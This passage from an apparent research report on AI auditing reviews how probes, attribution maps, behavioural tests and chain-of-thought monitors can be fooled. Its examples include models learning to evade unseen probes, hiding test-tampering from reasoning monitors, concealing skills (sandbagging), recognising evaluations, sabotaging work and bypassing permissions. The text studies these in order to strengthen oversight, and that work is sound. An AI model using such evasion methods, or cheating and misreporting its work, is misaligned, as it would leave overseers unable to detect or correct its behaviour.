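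Probes can have a similar problem. McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural Chameleons* that learning to evade some probes can let a model evade others it has never encountered.

Before relying on a tool, auditors can estimate how much it overlaps with the developer's. They can train practice models against the developer's tool, on tasks where they know the right answers, and measure how much each candidate tool deteriorates. By this test, LIME is a better check than Integrated Gradients on a network trained with input gradients, since the penalty that reduced the Integrated Gradients score to zero left the LIME score at 32.1. A second language model is a doubtful check on a model trained against the first. The estimate depends on how closely the practice models resemble the one under audit, so auditors need to know which tools the developers used, whether gradients passed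 through them, and who supplied the labels.

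## Can behavioural tests restore independence?

In a behavioural test, the auditor looks only at a model's outputs for particular inputs. The test uses no probe, attribution map or alignment that training could have distorted, although training may still have covered the inputs. But many mechanisms can produce the same answers, so a right answer supports a description of the model's mechanism only if rival mechanisms would probably have produced a different one.

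### Inputs on which the rivals disagree

Suppose two digit-pointer grids both have a 3 at the top right, a 5 at the bottom left and an 8 at the bottom right. The pointer is 2 in one grid and 9 in the other. Four possible networks would answer as follows:

| How the network works | Answer when the pointer is 2 | Answer when the pointer is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the description | 3 | 8 |
| Always reports the top-right digit | 3 | 3 |
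| Rules out answers that never went with that pointer in training | Not 1, 2 or 3 | Not 0, 7, 8 or 9 |
| Follows the description, but answers 0 if it sees a smudge | 3 | 8 |

An answer of 3 to the first grid counts against the network that rules answers out, but not against the one that always reports the top-right digit. An answer of 8 to the second grid counts against both. Neither answer can reveal the smudge habit, because both grids are clean.

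Geiger and colleagues tested networks on grids like these, with digit combinations that were missing from the training grids. They compared interchange intervention training with multi-task training, the digit-reading method described earlier, and with data augmentation. For data augmentation, they replaced a random quarter of one image with a random quarter of another and labelled the result with the causal model.

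| Training | Correct answers, new combinations | Interchange accuracy, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| Multi-task | 0.00% | 20.50% |
| Data augmentation | 90.90% | 92.00% |
| Interchange | 93.93% | 94.85% |
| Interchange and multi-task | 96.01% | 96.64% |

All five networks answered more than 99% of the training grids correctly. The first two got none of the new combinations right, as we would expect if they had learned to rule answers out. Their interchange accuracy of about 20% probably comes from swaps that happened to put a familiar digit in the corner the pointer selects.

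The other three clearly had not learned to rule those answers out. It is less clear that they had learned the pointer rule, because data augmentation and swaps between positions can both supply the missing combinations during training. There are only 10,000 combinations of four digits, and a network that had memorised an answer for each would also pass. To test for memorisation, developers would have to keep some complete combinations out of the training grids, the augmented images and the swaps.

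### Two language tasks

ReaSCAN, the second task in the same paper, gives a network a command, such as to walk to a small red circle, and a grid of several objects. The network must output the actions that take an agent to the right object. The causal model reads the size, colour and shape from the command, finds the object, calculates the horizontal and vertical distances to it, and produces the actions.

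Geiger and colleagues held back four kinds of example. The networks had seen yellow circles and red squares but no commands about yellow squares, and big cylinders but no commands about small ones. In two further experiments, they had never had to reach a target to the agent's south-west, or never needed more than ten actions. The table gives the percentage of action sequences that were exactly right, averaged over three runs:

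| Training | New colour | New size | New direction | Longer routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0% | 41.7% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Multi-task | 76.9% | 39.5% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| Interchange | 74.1% | 65.7% | 0.3% | 10.2% |
| Interchange and multi-task | 80.4% | 74.8% | 14.7% | 25.8% |

Interchange training helped most with new sizes. Multi-task training did about as well as interchange training on new colours. Combining the two gave the best result on every test, but even a network trained both ways usually failed on new directions and longer routes.

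The causal model works for every direction, so a network that followed it would also reach targets to the south-west. A success rate of 0.3% is enough to reject the description for those inputs without looking inside the network, but it doesn't show which step went wrong. The network may have calculated the distances correctly and then failed to produce the three left turns that these routes require.

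The third task, MQNLI, shows that a network can also answer almost perfectly without matching its description. BERT, a language model, must decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The description is a causal model with one intermediate variable, the relation between the two sentences' verb phrases, such as "happily eats some stale bread" and "eat some bread". When this variable was placed in the sixth layer or later, interchange training brought both answer accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100%. Data augmentation also produced nearly perfect answers, but very low interchange accuracy.

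The two networks gave practically the same answers, so an auditor can't tell from those answers which network stores the relation where the description puts it. The low interchange score doesn't prove that the augmented network never computes the relation, because the network might compute it somewhere else. More sentences of the same kind wouldn't resolve where each network stores the relation, just as more ordinary images couldn't separate shape from hue in the coloured digits. An auditor who only wants to know whether the answers will be right may be satisfied with either network.

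### Better maps and better generalisation

Interchange accuracy and correct answers rose together on the digit-pointer grids, but this does not establish that a network with a good conformity score will cope with new inputs. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested a similar assumption about attribution maps, also called saliency maps. They initially expected networks with better maps to generalise better.

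They trained networks to diagnose pneumonia and enlarged hearts from chest X-rays, and built a misleading cue into each set of images. For pneumonia, 90% of the sick patients in the training images had been X-rayed from the same side (front or back), and the test images reversed this pattern. For enlarged hearts, the cue was which of two imaging centres had supplied the image. Each image also had a mask showing where the relevant evidence should be. The mask was a set of boxes around the signs of disease on the pneumonia images, and a circle that excluded the edges on the heart images.

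The researchers tried several ways of making networks ignore everything outside the mask. The method of Ross and colleagues and a variant called GradMask both penalise input gradients outside the mask. ActDiff instead shuffles the pixels there and penalises any resulting change in the network's activations. A simpler approach trains the network only on shuffled images.

In the table, AUC measures how well a network's scores separate sick patients from healthy ones, and 0.5 is again no better than guessing. Overlap measures how well the pixels most highlighted by input gradients match the mask, on a scale from 0 to 1.

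| Training | Pneumonia AUC | Pneumonia overlap | Heart AUC | Heart overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

On the pneumonia images, GradMask produced the best maps, but its diagnoses were no better than guessing. ActDiff gave the best diagnoses, with slightly worse maps than ordinary training. On the heart images, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the maps and the diagnoses, but training on shuffled images gave the best diagnoses without improving the maps. When the researchers removed the misleading cue, GradMask still improved the heart maps, from 0.48 to 0.55, but the AUC hardly changed.

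Overlap and generalisation did rise together on a set of artificial images, where the task was to count crosses and the misleading cue was a box in one corner. A mask can exclude a box, but the direction an X-ray is taken from affects the whole picture, including the part inside the mask. Viviano and colleagues suggest that cues inside the mask may explain their results. They also warn that the relationship may be stronger elsewhere, because they used small data sets with large, deliberate differences between training and testing.

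A good map of the lungs is therefore poor evidence that a network will diagnose new patients correctly. Inferring where a network looks from how well it diagnoses is just as risky, so ActDiff's improvement on new pneumonia patients doesn't confirm that the network looks only at the signs of disease.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

For language models, an auditor can turn a description into predictions about what happens when someone changes the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this approach with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It has four steps:

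1. Run the model under study on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have a second language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an agent propose causes, edit the prompt to test them, and measure how each edit changes the frequency of the behaviour. It usually makes 5 to 15 edits.
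4. Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program that contained the function randomNum(max, min). It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the code returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b". It had apparently treated the first number as an upper limit because of the original names. A complete investigation costs $1 to $2.

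The researchers rely on the measured effects of the edits rather than the written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They used these measurements to build a test of interpretability tools. In the test, another language model, the predictor, reads a conversation and estimates the probability that a proposed edit would substantially change the behaviour. The right answer is yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed it by at most 15. The predictor cannot easily dismiss the unsuccessful edits, because the investigating agent had thought them worth trying.

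Some predictors could also use a tool that reads the model's activations. Activation oracles answer questions about activations, natural-language autoencoders describe them in words, and sparse autoencoders break them down into labelled features. All three had helped in earlier audits. The AUCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma were:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
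|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same for a second model under study, and more tool calls and better instructions made no difference.

The tools changed some of the predictors' answers, but gains in some cases offset losses in others. In one of the losses, Gemma had to look up a channel on the streaming site Twitch and supplied a name, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default value in an unrelated tool listed in the prompt. The natural-language autoencoder's output contained many references to famous streamers, so the predictor took the name to be Gemma's choice of a celebrity and predicted that changing the default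 would have no effect, but changing it eliminated the behaviour.

Tool outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see in the conversation, but they almost never connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for only three of 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour.

Supporters of these tools often argue that the tools are best at suggesting explanations for people to check. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested an explanation. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In all four cases, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

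The test was limited to predictors that read activations without changing them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment. It also covers only behaviour whose cause can be isolated by editing a prompt, and an auditor who can do that does not need to predict the result. In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues say that Anthropic uses such tools mainly for questions with no known answer. For example, its reports on new models have included the claim that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. They point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them if it had thought doing so was illegitimate. They still consider the tools valuable, but think causal claims based on the tools' outputs should be treated only as suggestive.

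CHIVE's explanations describe how prompts affect behaviour, not how a model computes its answers. Its method could still test a trained-in explanation, because an auditor can use the explanation to predict the effect of an edit and then measure the actual effect. The measurement is valid whoever proposed the edit, and it doesn't depend on a tool that training may have distorted.

### Training models to predict their own behaviour

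The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour. They then tested the models on a different kind of question. In one test, a user describes a dispute and adds an opinion about who was in the wrong, and the model must say whether its verdict would change without that opinion.

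The smaller model initially said yes every time, which gave it an accuracy of 50%. After training, its accuracy was about 86%, compared with 78% for Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. When the hint was a suggested answer to an exam question, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the larger model's from 59% to 72%. Both models also improved on new CHIVE investigations, including some based on a different source of conversations, and performed nearly as well as Opus.

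This is unusually broad generalisation, since earlier training of this kind had mostly carried over only to similar hints. But the models may not have learned to inspect their own workings. When the researchers trained a different model on the same data about the 8-billion-parameter Qwen, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. A second pairing gave the same result. An auditor should therefore treat a trained model's prediction about itself like an outsider's forecast and check it by running the edit.

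Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak language models predict the effects of edits, but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Audits of planted objectives

An auditor who can't think of the right edit needs a way to search for hidden behaviour. Researchers study this by planting an objective in a model and asking others to find it. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, the model aimed to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and had been trained to conceal this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the aim. The teams could use several methods, including sparse autoencoders, so the result doesn't show what behavioural tests could have achieved alone.

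Sheshadri and colleagues directly compared black-box and white-box tools on their 56 models, and the best black-box tool beat every white-box one. That tool has the model continue raw text instead of answering a user. It was especially effective on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, with a success rate of up to 86.6%. This is probably because the models were reproducing something like their training documents, so the tool might do much worse on a behaviour that no document describes.

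White-box tools sometimes helped. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigating agent identified this in one of 16 runs using chat alone, eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder and 15 of 16 with text continuation. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped the agent find this habit, but the agent found it in up to 15 of 16 runs when it had the model write messages as if it were the user. Some of those imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed.

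These success rates also indicate how much an auditor learns from an unsuccessful search. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a model has no undescribed habit, and that the auditor can rule out any false leads. A search that would find a habit 58% of the time raises this to 85% if it finds nothing:

0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.42) = 0.85

The models hardest to audit had learned from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing. For these models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, so an unsuccessful search would raise the probability only to 75%.

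Even clear evidence can get lost in a large audit. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test with two harmless models and three that sometimes sabotaged Anthropic's work but had not been trained to hide it. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly, but the auditor's overall report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor had recorded incriminating behaviour by the other two, but this was obscured in the averages over about 2,100 conversations. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring ones.

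Black-box methods don't always do better. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran an exercise with models that concealed their abilities. They found that behavioural checks failed and that probes were more promising, though they also raised false alarms.

The way researchers plant a behaviour may matter as much as the tool used to detect it. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues used seven training methods to plant harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. When a new model learned the quirk only by imitating the answers of one of these models, the average fell to 16.3%.

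Two models can therefore behave alike and still differ greatly in what an internal tool reveals. This may also help reconcile the CHIVE results with the earlier successes of the same tools. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a planted quirk often appears in the activations as a concept unrelated to the prompt, which makes it easy to spot. An ordinary mistake usually has a cause in the prompt. Nobody knows whether a habit left out of a trained-in explanation would look more like a planted quirk or an ordinary mistake.

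### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the digit-pointer network, language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In all six models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe could distinguish the activations for test prompts from those for real ones, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it realises that its actions have no consequences.

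To see how much this could matter, suppose a model departs from its description on 1% of inputs. As before, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of exposing this. Now suppose the model recognises 90% of the checks as tests and follows the description whenever it does. Only 0.1% of the checks would then reveal the deviation, and the chance of missing it would be

0.999³⁰⁰ = 0.74

If the checks all have the same telltale feature, the model may recognise every one of them, and running more would not help.

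It is uncertain how often models act on this knowledge, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews mixed evidence. In one study, altering activations to change models' awareness of a test also changed their behaviour on safety questions, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In another, adding statements about being tested to models' written reasoning, or removing them, had little effect on the models' answers. The possibility is still already affecting audits. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

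The same paper describes a possible remedy. Researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations during the test so that it behaved as it did with real users. An auditor using this method would need access to the model's internals, and the behavioural result would depend on whether the adjustment had worked.

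## What happened when models' written explanations were trained on?

Language models can also explain themselves in words. Many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and some can describe afterwards what they did. A chain of thought isn't strictly a trained-in explanation, because nobody writes it in advance for the model to match. But developers can reward a model for producing one that looks acceptable, much as they can reward a network for a high conformity score. Some developers have done this on purpose and others by accident, so there is already evidence from large models of how such training affects explanations.

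### Faithful reasoning and monitorable reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures monitorability, which it defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated or relied on a hint. This is less demanding than requiring the chain of thought to be fully faithful. Because monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, a better monitor can raise it without any change to the model.

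Guan and colleagues describe two ways in which monitoring can fail. The relevant information may be missing from the reasoning, which is a failure of faithfulness, or it may be present in a form that the monitor can't understand, which is a failure of legibility. They consider complete faithfulness hard or impossible to measure. Researchers can at least check a monitor's predictions, and OpenAI does so with three kinds of test:

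- **Intervention:** researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed.
- **Process:** experts list the few possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor must identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome:** researchers establish separately whether the model did something, such as cheat on a coding task, and the monitor must predict this from the reasoning.

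On almost every test, monitors did much better when they could see the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. Monitorability also persisted through two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, in which OpenAI did not aim to shape the reasoning itself. Monitorability was very low on one task about telling users what they want to hear.

These scores need the same statistical care as conformity scores. For the intervention tests, Guan and colleagues collected 30 responses with the change and 30 without it, and kept every question on which the change seemed to have an effect in the expected direction. But a change that does nothing will seem to have such an effect about half the time, and a monitor can't find the reason for an effect that doesn't exist. Including such questions produced a false drop in monitorability late in one training run. The researchers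 now use 60% of the responses to choose the questions and the other 40% to compute the score.

### Penalising suspicious reasoning

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes the best-known experiment on training against a chain of thought, by Baker and colleagues. A model received a partly written program and had to make all its tests pass, which it could do by fixing the program or by tampering with the tests. Another model, GPT-4o, monitored it for cheating. Before any training against the monitor, the model often said outright in its reasoning that it planned to cheat, and the monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions.

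The researchers then lowered the model's reward whenever its reasoning triggered the monitor. The model completed more tasks honestly and cheated less than a model trained without this penalty, but the monitor caught almost none of its remaining cheating.

An auditor might regret this training even if it reduces cheating, as these invented figures show. Suppose a model cheats on 40% of tasks, and the monitor flags 90% of the cheating and no honest work. If the monitor finds nothing in the reasoning, the chance that the model cheated is 0.04 ÷ 0.64, or about 6%. Now suppose the penalty cuts cheating to 25% of tasks, but the monitor flags only 2% of it. If the monitor finds nothing, the chance that the model cheated is then 0.245 ÷ 0.995, or about 25%, which is what the auditor would have estimated without the monitor.

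OpenAI notes that the cheating in this experiment could go unnoticed only because the monitor saw the model's reasoning but not its actions, which included altering the tests. The result therefore shows that the reasoning stopped being a reliable check, though a monitor that saw the actions could still have caught the cheating. OpenAI recommends against strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning of its most advanced models. It grants that light pressure can produce more capable and better-behaved models, but warns that it will be hard to tell when a model has begun to hide its intentions.

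Later work has reproduced the effect on open models. One such paper, *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, used simple programming problems. The effect may not occur under every reward. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) describes research by Kaufmann and colleagues that distinguishes whether a reward for reasoning agrees with the reward for the outcome, conflicts with it or has no bearing on it. The two rewards conflicted in the OpenAI experiment, because a model got the highest reward by cheating successfully while its reasoning looked innocent.

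### Effects on reasoning that nobody trained

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training can make a model's reasoning less revealing even when monitors read only the final output. This can happen for two reasons. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may also start to write safe-looking reasoning. Second, because the model writes its reasoning before its output, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces both. The paper proposes a remedy for each problem.

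Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found in 2026 that the effect can also spread to new tasks, according to a summary in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*. They gave two small Qwen models multiple-choice questions along with information that the instructions said to ignore, such as a user's opinion or a leaked score. Training rewarded answers that used this information but penalised the models for revealing that they had used it. The penalty applied to the reasoning in some runs and only to a summary written afterwards in others.

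The researchers trained models on three tasks at a time, then tested them on a fourth and on medical questions where agreeing with the user could cause harm. With either penalty, the models kept using the forbidden information in the new tasks but rarely mentioned it in their reasoning. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model's reasoning on a task is unaffected by a penalty just because developers never applied one on that task.

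The experiment shows that this can happen, but gives little evidence of how often it does. It used one family of small models, and the published graphs show the clearest examples from four runs. The models also didn't need to reason to cheat, and misbehaviour that takes long planning might be harder to leave out of the text.

### Accidental training at Anthropic

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its report on the model Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought. Four months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that the company had accidentally trained on the chain of thought of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error gave the code that computes rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved office tasks, operating a computer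 through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, lists two earlier cases. Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4 to oversight during training, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid this. An error in training Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after finding that error.

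Redwood Research thinks inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the larger error. By the earlier formula for random checks, the chance of missing it would be about 1 in 4,000, compared with 99% for an error affecting 0.01% of samples. It also suggests an automated test that changes only the reasoning in a finished episode and checks whether the reward changes. This test would intervene on the training system instead of the model, and it could show directly whether the reasoning affects the reward.

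Redwood Research and Anthropic disagree less about the reasoning than the title of the criticism suggests. Redwood Research says the error significantly reduces its confidence that the reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error had a significant effect, and that it already had little confidence that any leading model's reasoning was a complete and accurate account. Redwood Research acknowledges that Anthropic's safety case didn't rely much on the reasoning, but is more worried that similar mistakes could undermine evaluations of much more dangerous models.

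Anthropic does defend the weaker claim that if the written reasoning doesn't legibly discuss a topic, the model probably isn't doing long, step-by-step reasoning about it, because it would have to fit all of that reasoning into the computation for a single token. One piece of evidence is that Mythos Preview did as well on mathematics problems when a paraphrase replaced its own reasoning, so it was not relying on a hidden code in the wording. But in tests where the model had to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long reasoning, up from roughly zero for earlier models. Anthropic still considers this ability low.

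The paraphrase test can't detect what the reasoning leaves out. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools indicated Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing this down. This finding is compatible with Anthropic's weaker claim, since a model may not need long reasoning to suspect a test. It also doesn't show that the accidental training was the cause, which would require comparing the model with a copy trained without the error. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that the accidents were not the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less than OpenAI's. He suspects that Anthropic's models don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and output, so ordinary training on outputs shapes both.

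### A similar error at OpenAI

The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI later disclosed a similar mistake. It had built a system to detect such errors automatically, and a scan of past training runs found that some graders, the language models that score a model's work, could read the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task).

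OpenAI investigated the effects and concluded that serious damage was unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines its evidence:

- Access to the reasoning made no measurable difference to the graders' scores.
- The models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no effect on the score.
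- In experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, various amounts of training failed to change the properties that OpenAI measured. All but one of these experiments applied pressure to more samples than the accident had affected in any released model.

Redwood Research says this evidence removed about 80% of the concern about deploying the models that the accident would otherwise have added. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. For instance, if two graders that can't see the reasoning disagreed 3% of the time because their instructions differed, OpenAI's comparison would miss a change in 1% of scores.

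In a more worrying scenario, the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers its reward only in those. They would make up 15 in every million trajectories overall, although the review gives a figure ten times as large. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal, and its monitorability score might not change because the rest of its reasoning would stay the same. Redwood Research puts the chance that the accident suppressed this kind of evidence at perhaps 3%. Even if it did, Redwood expects that an attempt to do something harmful would probably still show up in the reasoning. An auditor could therefore reasonably trust the reasoning more as a warning of harmful actions than as evidence that the model has no bad goals.

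Redwood Research also thinks outsiders should not focus too heavily on accidents like these. Companies train new models partly on text from older ones, which can pass on uninformative habits of reasoning. Training on outputs can also affect reasoning. Either effect could matter more than showing a grader 1.5% of trajectories.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that rewarded a model for admitting what it had done wrong, whereas the experiments above rewarded reasoning for looking innocent. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a confession listing the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and where it was unsure. A separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affected the reward for the answer.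 According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers added this step to 25% of the training.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)" but did not get the counts right, so the labels could fool a careless grader. In its confession, the model reported that it had failed to meet the requirement.

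The reward model scored each confession without labels showing whether the trained model had in fact followed its instructions, so a persuasive false confession could in principle earn a high score. To test this, the researchers had a weak model reward both the main answers and the confessions, and used a stronger evaluator that had no part in the training to judge the results. The trained model learned to exploit the weak judge in its main answers, which appeared to improve while getting worse. Its confessions still became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure.

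This is good evidence that training an explanation against an imperfect judge need not make it less honest. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth is usually easier for a model than inventing a coherent story that satisfies the judge. It also matters that answers and confessions are rewarded separately, because the model then gains nothing by concealing a failure. If developers later used confessions to penalise the answers, the model would have a reason to conceal its failures.

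OpenAI then tested the model on data sets that differed from its training data and were designed to provoke cheating, scheming and other misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would have been about 7% if the model misbehaved in 60% of cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in 20%.

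Most of the failures that confessions missed seem to have come from confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake that the model didn't notice. That is reassuring about deception, but it limits what an auditor can learn from confessions. Confessions cover whether the model followed its instructions, and a model might follow every instruction while working in a way that neither it nor its developers had recognised. OpenAI describes the study as a proof of concept that used relatively little computing power and data.

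### Training models to describe their own computations

Reports can also learn from experiments on the model's internals. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained language models, which they call explainers, to answer three kinds of question about a target model:

1. What kinds of text activate a particular direction in the target's activations?
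2. If activations from another sentence replace some of the target's own, how does its output change?
3. If someone removes a hint from a multiple-choice question, how does the target's answer change?

For the last two, researchers can find the right answer by running the experiment. This is firmer ground truth than a judge's opinion of a confession. With Qwen3-8B as the target, the explainers predicted the full result exactly this often:

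| Explainer | Replacing activations | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Before training, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen questions so that removing it would change the answer about half the time. Asking an untrained model about its own decisions was therefore nearly useless here.

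For the first kind of question, Li and colleagues trained a model on descriptions that an automated tool had written for features found by a sparse autoencoder in Llama-3.1-8B. On 1,550 features held back for testing, the model's descriptions scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to the tool's. Copying the description of the most similar feature in the training data scored 59.

The explainer's descriptions could resemble the tool's simply because it had learned to imitate them, so Li and colleagues also measured how well the descriptions predicted the target's real activations. A separate simulator model read each description and predicted where in a text the feature would be active. The explainer's descriptions scored 45.1 on this measure, slightly better than the tool's 43.3, so the explainer hadn't merely copied the tool's mistakes.

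The most demanding test used whole activations, which the tool had never labelled and the explainer had not been trained on. The explainer scored 49.7, compared with 38.9 for copying the nearest description. This is encouraging, but the simulator had learned from the same collection of labels, so it might share some of the explainer's errors. The researchers also trained explainers separately for each of the three kinds of question, so the results don't show that a model trained to predict the effect of a hint could accurately answer a different kind of question about itself.

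Li and colleagues argue that models have privileged access to their own workings, because models mostly explained themselves better than other models explained them. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of Llama-3.1-8B, described the later model's features as well as the later model did. The researchers think this is because the two models have similar activations. Such privileged access looks more like familiarity with a particular way of encoding information than like introspection. Any advantage may also depend on the task, since in Karvonen and colleagues' study of predictions about edited prompts, an unrelated model did as well as the model it was predicting.

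For an auditor, it matters more that the target model stayed fixed. Training could make a description misleading, but it couldn't change the target to suit the description, and anyone could check the description by repeating the experiments on the target. Li and colleagues suggest that developers could also do the reverse and train a model's behaviour to match its explanations. The earlier doubts about trained-in explanations would then apply. Even for the method they tested, they say that people must always check a model's descriptions of itself with more rigorous techniques when the stakes are high.

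## Should explanations be kept out of training so that audits can use them?

Developers could protect an auditor's tools by never training on them. Some AI safety researchers want this to be a firm rule, at least for tools that read a model's activations or its written reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in 2022 that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argued that penalising a model whenever a detector finds a bad thought partly improves the model's thoughts and partly makes the bad ones harder to detect.

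In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, proposed a rule that developers should train a model only on its outputs, never on the method that produces them or the techniques used to study that method. He argues that developers need those techniques to find out when the model is misbehaving. He calls breaking this rule "the most forbidden technique". Taken literally, the rule forbids interchange intervention training and penalties on attribution maps, since both put an interpretability method into the loss.

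Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes both arguments and accepts them for the obvious ways of training language models on interpretability. He makes an exception for tools good enough to detect any bad thought, but thinks such tools are unlikely.

### Is training on internals different from other training?

Some interpretability researchers object to this rule. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026) that all training puts pressure on some proxy for what developers want. Rewarding good answers can teach a model to give answers that only look good, yet developers routinely do it. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals, and thinks experiments should settle the matter. Internals might also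 let developers specify things that behaviour can't show, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew someone was watching.

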